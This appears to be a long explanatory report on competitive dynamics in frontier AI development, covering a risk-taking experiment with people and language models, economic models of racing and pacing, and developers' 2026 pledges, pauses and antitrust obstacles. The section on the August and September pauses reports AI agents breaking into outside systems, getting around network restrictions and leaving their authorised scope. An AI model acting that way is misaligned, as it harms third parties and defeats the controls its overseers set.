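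The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected safer play with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. A group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose it 64% of the time. They also expected people's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

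The game's rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright and, even in the 90% group, runs only a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. One unsafe move therefore gave a higher expected score than none in every group.

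People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 70%. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but in the statistical analysis this holds mainly after rounds in which both had played Safe. After those rounds, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and describe them as exploratory.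 A new experiment should test the patterns before anyone relies on them.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

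The models also played more uniformly than people did. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the human players. Every race that Claude Opus 5 played fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. If developers left such decisions to copies of one model, the copies might all make the same mistake, whereas a group of people would probably include some who were more careful.

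Models told they worked for a very risk-tolerant executive chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often than the same models told they worked for a very cautious one. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences the outcome more than the rules of the race do.

Pham and colleagues also tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Some moves that look strategic in such games may result from calculation errors. Larger models may do better, but producing correctly formatted moves doesn't prove that they do.

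Two of the models also played in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The simplest theory predicts that danger rises steadily with the number of competitors, but these results don't show that pattern. The payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

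### From the game to the companies

The experiment can't show that competition causes people to take risks, because it had no comparison group that developed the technology without a rival. The game also gave the whole £2 prize to whoever was ahead, a winner-take-all split that AI companies have not faced in the market so far. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from a real AI disaster would fall on others. That should make companies less careful than the players were, unless their staff care about strangers or fear the law.

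Companies also decide differently from the participants, who had two minutes to choose between two buttons. A developer has months, a board, lawyers and employees who can object or resign. Those people might restrain a hasty executive, or they might feel the same pressure from a competitor. The most plausible lesson is that developers respond to each other's last move, because that was the clearest pattern among the human players and doesn't depend on the size of the prize. If the pattern holds for companies, one developer visibly taking a shortcut or a precaution could lead others across the industry to do the same.

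The theory is also worth taking seriously because the leading developers are so close. In June 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, two leaders who are that close, and know it, give up nearly all their precautions if the winner takes everything. Real developers have not done that, perhaps because they expect to share the market, doubt that a week's lead decides anything, or value safety for its own sake.

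Real AI companies may be able to influence each other in ways the experiment's participants could not. Participants saw their rival's moves but had no way to make a promise, inspect the other company or agree to slow down together. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding such options to future experiments to see whether they stop one unsafe move from leading to the next.

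## When rivals can slow down together without a law

Companies can watch their rivals and change course, unlike the teams in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors. A rival's decision to stop may be a good reason to stop too. The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* criticizes public debate for mostly assuming that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always the better choice. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when profit-seeking rivals would hold back without a law.

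### Where the race stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. It depends only on the leader's level of technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped.

A firm that carries on a little longer raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. When both firms have reached level t, stopping is better if

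∂ log π / ∂(own level) ≤ λ(t)

where π is the firm's profit and λ(t) the hazard. The left side is the proportional rise in profit from a little more progress, assuming the rival stays where it is. If progress raises profit at a rate of 30% a year and the hazard is 0.2 a year, the firm carries on. If the hazard is 0.4, it stops.

As the first section explained, if the two sides are equal, each firm can count on its rival to stop when it does, so the race goes no further.

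That limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half each year. (The paper gives no length for its unit of time, so the years here are an assumption.) Progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 through a better product, and at a further 0.5 through customers taken from an equally advanced rival. In one equilibrium, both firms carry on until the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 years, with a 78% chance that disaster has struck by then. No equilibrium ends before 1.9 years, when the chance is 44%. But firms that advance together take no customers from each other, so they would do best to agree to stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, after one year, when the chance of disaster is 22%.

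### When news travels slowly

If a rival takes time to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm falls behind while the danger continues. Another of the paper's examples has a hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing. Profit rises at a rate of 50% a year with a firm's own progress and falls at 25% with its rival's, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. The paper's formulas then give these values:

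| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after a month on average | 9.1 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after two years on average | 3.2 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |

Racing until disaster is an equilibrium here only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, and even then there are other equilibria in which both firms stop. The threshold is this high because racing is so dangerous, and it falls to seven years at a lower hazard of 0.6.

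Faster news still leaves a smaller problem because each firm would rather stop second. With a delay of one month, the firm that stops second gets 9.6 and the first gets 9.1, so both may wait a while before stopping. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

In practice, outsiders can easily mistake a delayed release for a pause in development.

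### Three levels of trust

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would respond sensibly. Now suppose that there is some chance that the rival will never stop, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is not like this. In the same example, with a hazard of 1 and an average delay of two years, there are three possibilities:

- Below about 9% trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
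- Between 9% and 17%, a firm will stop if it expects its rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't go first. Stopping together and racing until disaster are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, going first can pay. Two sensible firms might still race forever, but the chance is limited. At 50% trust it is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is high. At a hazard of 0.6, the middle range disappears, and firms race in every equilibrium unless trust is at least 38%. Crossing a threshold doesn't make anyone safe, either. If each firm has a 50% chance of being sensible, there is a 75% chance that at least one isn't, and one firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster.

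Faster detection can make it harder for rivals to stop together before it makes it easier. In the example with a hazard of 1 and trust of about 8%, the firms can still stop together if news of a rival's actions takes more than 2.3 years on average, because a firm that waited to check on its rival would spend years exposed to the danger. With faster news, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm prefers to see the other stop first, and neither does. Once the average delay falls below about seven months, they can stop together again, because a firm that stops first can count on a quick response.

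This is a weak reason to worry about half-finished inspection schemes, because in this example better detection does harm only if trust is between about 7% and 12%.

### Keeping pace with safety research

A company that pauses development can later resume it. *Racing to Ruin* doesn't model this, and notes that its limit on the race no longer holds if firms can resume. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety, which covers alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. There is danger only while the leader's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached, so if the leader pauses above that level, the danger remains until safety catches up.

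Firms can avoid disaster by pacing, which means developing more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's does.

Let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, and suppose that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 0.25 a year in profit growth from its own progress, but gains back 0.15 because its rival has slowed too. The net cost is

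(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Joint pacing therefore pays both firms more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 0.1. This compares what the firms get when they act alike. It doesn't show that either of them would choose to slow down. For that, the paper has a theorem with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.1, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level with safety cannot pace forever in equilibrium.
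- From 0.1 to (1 − g)α, or 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The lower cutoff is the point where the joint payoffs are equal. A firm that starts level with safety and races gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it will never accept less by pacing. The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival always races. Slowing down costs that leader 0.25 a year in profit growth and doesn't make the rival slow down. When the hazard is above 0.25, a period of safety is still worth the lost growth.

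With a discount rate of 30% a year, which the cutoffs don't depend on in this example, the payoffs are:

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one year of racing | Each firm's payoff if both pace | Each firm's payoff if both race | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 14% | 5 | 4 | Both |
| 0.30 | 26% | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing |

The middle row is much like the assurance game in the first section. Firms can keep to the pacing equilibrium by each threatening to race forever if the other abandons it.

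Faster safety research makes restraint easier because pacing then means giving up less speed. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1.

Whether rivals pause also depends on how long safety will take to catch up. At a hazard of 0.3, two firms that are level with each other but ahead of safety will pause if that takes less than about 2.3 years. If it takes longer, they race, because they would lose too much and face too much danger by waiting. At a hazard of 0.15, they will wait only about a year.

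The pacing equilibrium is also demanding for the leader, because a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. The leader might prefer a trade like those Stafford and Trager (2022) study in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement. But if technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

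### Hidden models

Companies often have models that their rivals haven't seen. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* accounts for this by assuming that firms see each other's models only after a fixed delay, when the models are deployed. A firm can therefore race in secret during that delay. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

How much delay pacing can survive depends on the hazard. In the example above, the paper's formula gives these limits:

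| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

Joint racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the delay, under the weaker test the paper uses here. If a rival will race regardless, a firm that is level with it can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months, which would be within the limit in every row but the first. But the model assumes that a hidden system does no harm and has no use until it is deployed, and Anthropic's staff have used unreleased models for research. A hidden lead that speeds up further research would grow faster than the model assumes, so the real limits are probably shorter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by tracking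 their internal progress.

That advice seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that teams should sometimes keep their capabilities secret. But the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. When firms can respond, a rival that sees a breach can punish it, which makes cheating less attractive.

### What this does to the race argument

Fudenberg and Koh's results show that the third step of the race argument does not always hold. Competing firms can avoid a race if they think the danger to their own profits is large enough, notice each other's moves quickly enough and trust each other to respond. If any of these conditions fails, the race can continue even when every firm would be better off without it.

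Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can slow deployment, because firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience. Premature deployment is more likely when moving first brings an advantage and when the firms' technologies are closely related. The second condition probably fits frontier developers, which train similar models in similar ways.

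Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that restraint is as hard as people suppose. She points out that four of the people apparently caught up in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. This is evidence for the first condition, perceived danger, but it provides little evidence about detection or trust.

Greater danger doesn't always help, either. In *Racing to Ruin* the danger ends when the firms stop, but some risks might remain, for instance if the finished models could still escape control. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then stops only when the proportional gain in profit is no larger than

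λ′(t) / (r + λ(t))

where λ′(t) is how fast the hazard grows with further progress and r is the discount rate. Suppose the gain is 0.2, r is 0.1 and the hazard is growing by 0.05. At a hazard of 0.1, the right side is 0.25 and the firm stops. At a hazard of 0.4, it is 0.1 and the firm carries on. It expects to lose everything soon anyway, so it has little reason to avoid some additional risk.

### More than two firms

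The limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for larger groups, as long as every firm sees immediately when another stops. The last firm still active would rather stop, so the firm before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first.

The more rivals a firm has, the harder it is to trust them all to stop. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, a firm with one rival can be 90% confident that it is willing, but a firm with five can be only 59% confident that all of them are.

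Each lab may also take only part of the danger into account. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader's technology matters, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that any lab's research can cause a catastrophe that ruins them all. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but causes only part of the total danger, so it has less reason to wait. At the racing speed Gan assumes, a month's delay by all the labs would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. One lab's delay would lower it by about 0.028 if there are three equal labs, and by about 0.014 if there are six and the total danger is the same.

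Gan also describes how publishing research could slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others. The labs would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls well short of this because it is late and incomplete and also helps foreign rivals.

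### Firms that disagree about the danger

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms agree on the size of the hazard. If the firms disagree, the more optimistic one can set the pace for both, as in the first section's example. This also happens in the pacing example if firm A thinks the hazard is 0.05 and firm B thinks it is 0.3, because B can't lower the danger by falling behind while A races.

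More trust wouldn't help here, because B already predicts A's behaviour correctly. Pacing could become possible if evidence persuaded A that the hazard was above 0.1. But Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, and warn that racing encourages secrecy, which makes open debate about the risks harder.

Another problem arises if each lab believes it is more careful than its competitors. Slowing down then looks dangerous as well as bad for the lab, because it gives the lead to someone less careful. Lawfare describes this reasoning and recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, asked all labs to pause training for six months. No lab did. Lawfare argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. The labs may also have thought the danger was too small to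 justify a pause.

### Losses that fall on others

In all these models, a disaster costs firms only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses. Gan also leaves out losses beyond the labs, so even the pace the labs would choose together could be too fast for everyone else.

In the pacing example, suppose a disaster would cause other people losses nine times as large as what the two firms expect to earn from pacing, and that these losses grow in step with profits. If everyone's losses are counted, pacing becomes better than racing at a hazard of about 0.01, a tenth of the level at which the firms would prefer it. Including what other people gain from faster progress would raise the 0.01 threshold. Between 0.01 and 0.1, both firms would rather race than pace, so neither quicker detection nor greater trust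 would slow them down.

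## What developers have done to restrain themselves

Several developers have promised to slow down, and some did so in 2026. Their record shows how much restraint companies will accept when no law requires it, and how much of that restraint depends on their rivals.

### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 charter. It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and so far it has kept competing with all of them.

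In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capabilities, as Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo* reported. They also thought that stopping development would require a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. No such agreement followed. Fifteen American companies did sign voluntary safety commitments with the Biden administration that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

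At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each agreed to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. The commitments aren't conditional on what rivals do. But there is no penalty for breaking them, and each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's dispute with METR over whether Anthropic's models had already doubled the pace of research shows how much discretion this gives companies.

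Anthropic had made a firmer pledge in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

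Both changes make sense for a company that expects a less careful rival to take its place. But they also weaken the pledges in a close race, the situation that worries people most, because no company then has the significant lead required for a pause to begin.

### "If everyone else does"

Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos in January 2026 were conditional in the same way, since both favoured slowing down if their competitors did too. Two promises of this kind don't get anyone to slow down, because both companies can keep them even if neither slows down.

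Neither Hassabis nor Amodei planned to slow down first. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of memory chips and other parts were holding the industry back, and that this "may be a good thing". Amodei published a 19,000-word essay that month arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as essentially a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. At that point Amodei had a more concrete plan for slowing China than for slowing Anthropic. At Davos, he compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, El Español's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google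 DeepMind* (2026) reports.

By June, Amodei was writing that transparency laws and export controls were not enough. That month, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Hassabis turned to the government in July, proposing a standards body for frontier developers modelled on FINRA, the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, TheZvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the proposal had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous.

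### The pauses of August and September

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

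OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after another agent got around its network restrictions. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman later said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

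*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". That is believable, because its rivals kept releasing models. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents attack other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations, and it can't sell an agent that customers are afraid to run. The market argument for safety works best for failures like these, which outsiders could see.

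### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and linked his central phrase to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their misbehavior. But he now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment.

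His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development but would let others check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

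Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support within 24 hours for Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. They supported different things. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

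Nobody offered a date, a speed or a limit on computing power. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Martin notes that Altman did say safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. The delay might relieve some of the investor pressure that Martin considers a strong incentive against slowing down.

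### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. A pact to train smaller models or release them later could look a lot like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled.

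A safety motive is not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

A developer can still legally slow down on its own, and developers can usually agree on common safety tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. The more directly an agreement would slow the race, for example by setting release dates or limiting the size of training runs, the greater the legal risk. Even a public offer carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using a call with investors to tell its main rival the terms on which it would end a price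 war. A chief executive who offers to delay a model if others delay theirs is making a similar conditional offer, though not about prices.

The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter could cover, for example, a shared test and a fixed wait after each training run. It wouldn't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or foreign regulators, and the department could change its mind.

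An exemption passed by Congress could block American lawsuits as well, but only for the conduct it described, and it wouldn't change European competition law. The Defense Production Act already offers narrower protection. Companies can defend themselves against antitrust claims by showing that they were carrying out a voluntary agreement the government had approved for national defence. Informal encouragement doesn't provide this protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that officials' tacit approval excused their price-fixing scheme.

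In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme that could involve less direct contact between rivals. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the related work, and the other developers pause theirs once they learn of the failure. In one version, a single auditor tests everyone's models, so the companies don't have to show each other their plans. Alaga and Schuett still regard antitrust law as an obstacle. A joint commitment to pause, made beforehand, would still be an agreement between rivals.

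### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text sets out four layers of control, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* summarises:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
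2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

None of this depends on what rivals do, and all of it could help prevent another break-in. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

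The accord doesn't call for developers to slow down, though its checks might affect their speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Rivals can discuss safety at those meetings, but a president's signature on a voluntary accord doesn't exempt them from antitrust law if they also discuss release dates.

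### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise on evaluators. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

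This is a real change from METR's earlier work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, much of the evidence was internal, and METR had seen only some of it, through other projects, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The new terms also protect METR's right to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

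The first big test of these terms had mixed results. METR was able to publish the finding that the pace had doubled, which was inconvenient for Anthropic as a company calling for a slowdown, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence from rivals and the public. Competition therefore left the evaluators with access but limited what everyone else could learn from them.

Rivals will respond to a breach of a slowdown agreement only if they hear about it. METR's embedded team may not share what it sees even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The rule protects trade secrets, but Google or OpenAI would learn of a secret training run only if METR published the fact and Anthropic had no right to redact it. An agreement to slow down would need to let evaluators always report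 a breach, even when they can't publish the details.

Six people can't examine everything at Anthropic, even with employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he considers Anthropic's arrangement a pilot (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval before they publish.

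OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced equivalent access by early December, although Altman had promised it within a day of Amodei's essay. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon had taken part in earlier pilot risk assessments with METR, but a pilot gives reviewers much less access than a permanent desk. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

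### The statements of November 30

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a framework for federal legislation and announced new steps that Anthropic had taken alone. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by then.

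Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" given how close the American developers are to one another, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it would take about nine such delays to gain one year, and in September he had asked for an extra year or two.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to security, alignment and safeguards, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

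Another new rule bars Anthropic from using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model during that time, so the rule restricts them less than it seems to. Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 roughly a month apart, and at that rate researchers would be without the newest model about half the time. Amodei wants a law to require a much longer wait.

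Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify any of this, since Anthropic alone knew the original date and decides when the work is good enough. METR's team may be able to check the dates, but it doesn't control the schedule. The delay also wasn't entirely new, since Anthropic's listing documents of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. That protection is good for safety, and it also stops rivals from stealing Anthropic's most valuable asset.

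Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at the close.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they also say developers alone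 should not decide how far AI may exceed people.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own figures. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to each correct next piece of text, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. For example, if a model gives a whole document a probability of 1 in 2^4,000, a laboratory that cuts the document into 1,000 pieces gets a typical probability of 1/16 per piece and a perplexity of 16. A laboratory that cuts it into 2,000 pieces gets a perplexity of 4. The measure could help rivals track each other only if they all used the same text and counted it the same way.

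The memo announced no new pause. According to UA.News, it also didn't specify what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did promise in the memo that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. As with the 2018 charter, OpenAI decides when the promise applies.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have answered either text. The day before, one of its senior executives, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told the Financial Times that Google was back among the leaders. He said the company would step up its work towards AGI, according to *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도* (이, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports. This doesn't contradict what Hassabis said at Davos, because a company can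 sincerely want everyone to pause and still speed up if others don't pause.

### Two ways to read the record

An optimistic interpretation is that developers have shown the race can be slowed. They stopped training runs, gave up planned release dates and gave outsiders access, all without a law requiring it and mostly without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Amodei attributes this to a "race to the top", in which companies take an interest in a responsible practice after job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

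Altman's quick promise to adopt embedded evaluators fits this account, but that practice takes little time, and more time-consuming steps haven't spread in the same way. OpenAI published a memo on the day Anthropic announced its delay, and Google had just said it was speeding up.

On the sceptical reading, companies pause when an incident forces them to and resume when the immediate problem is fixed or a rival gets too close. The August and September pauses fit this well, as do the revisions that let a company loosen its safeguards because of a competitor. Anthropic also kept releasing new models. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's listing.

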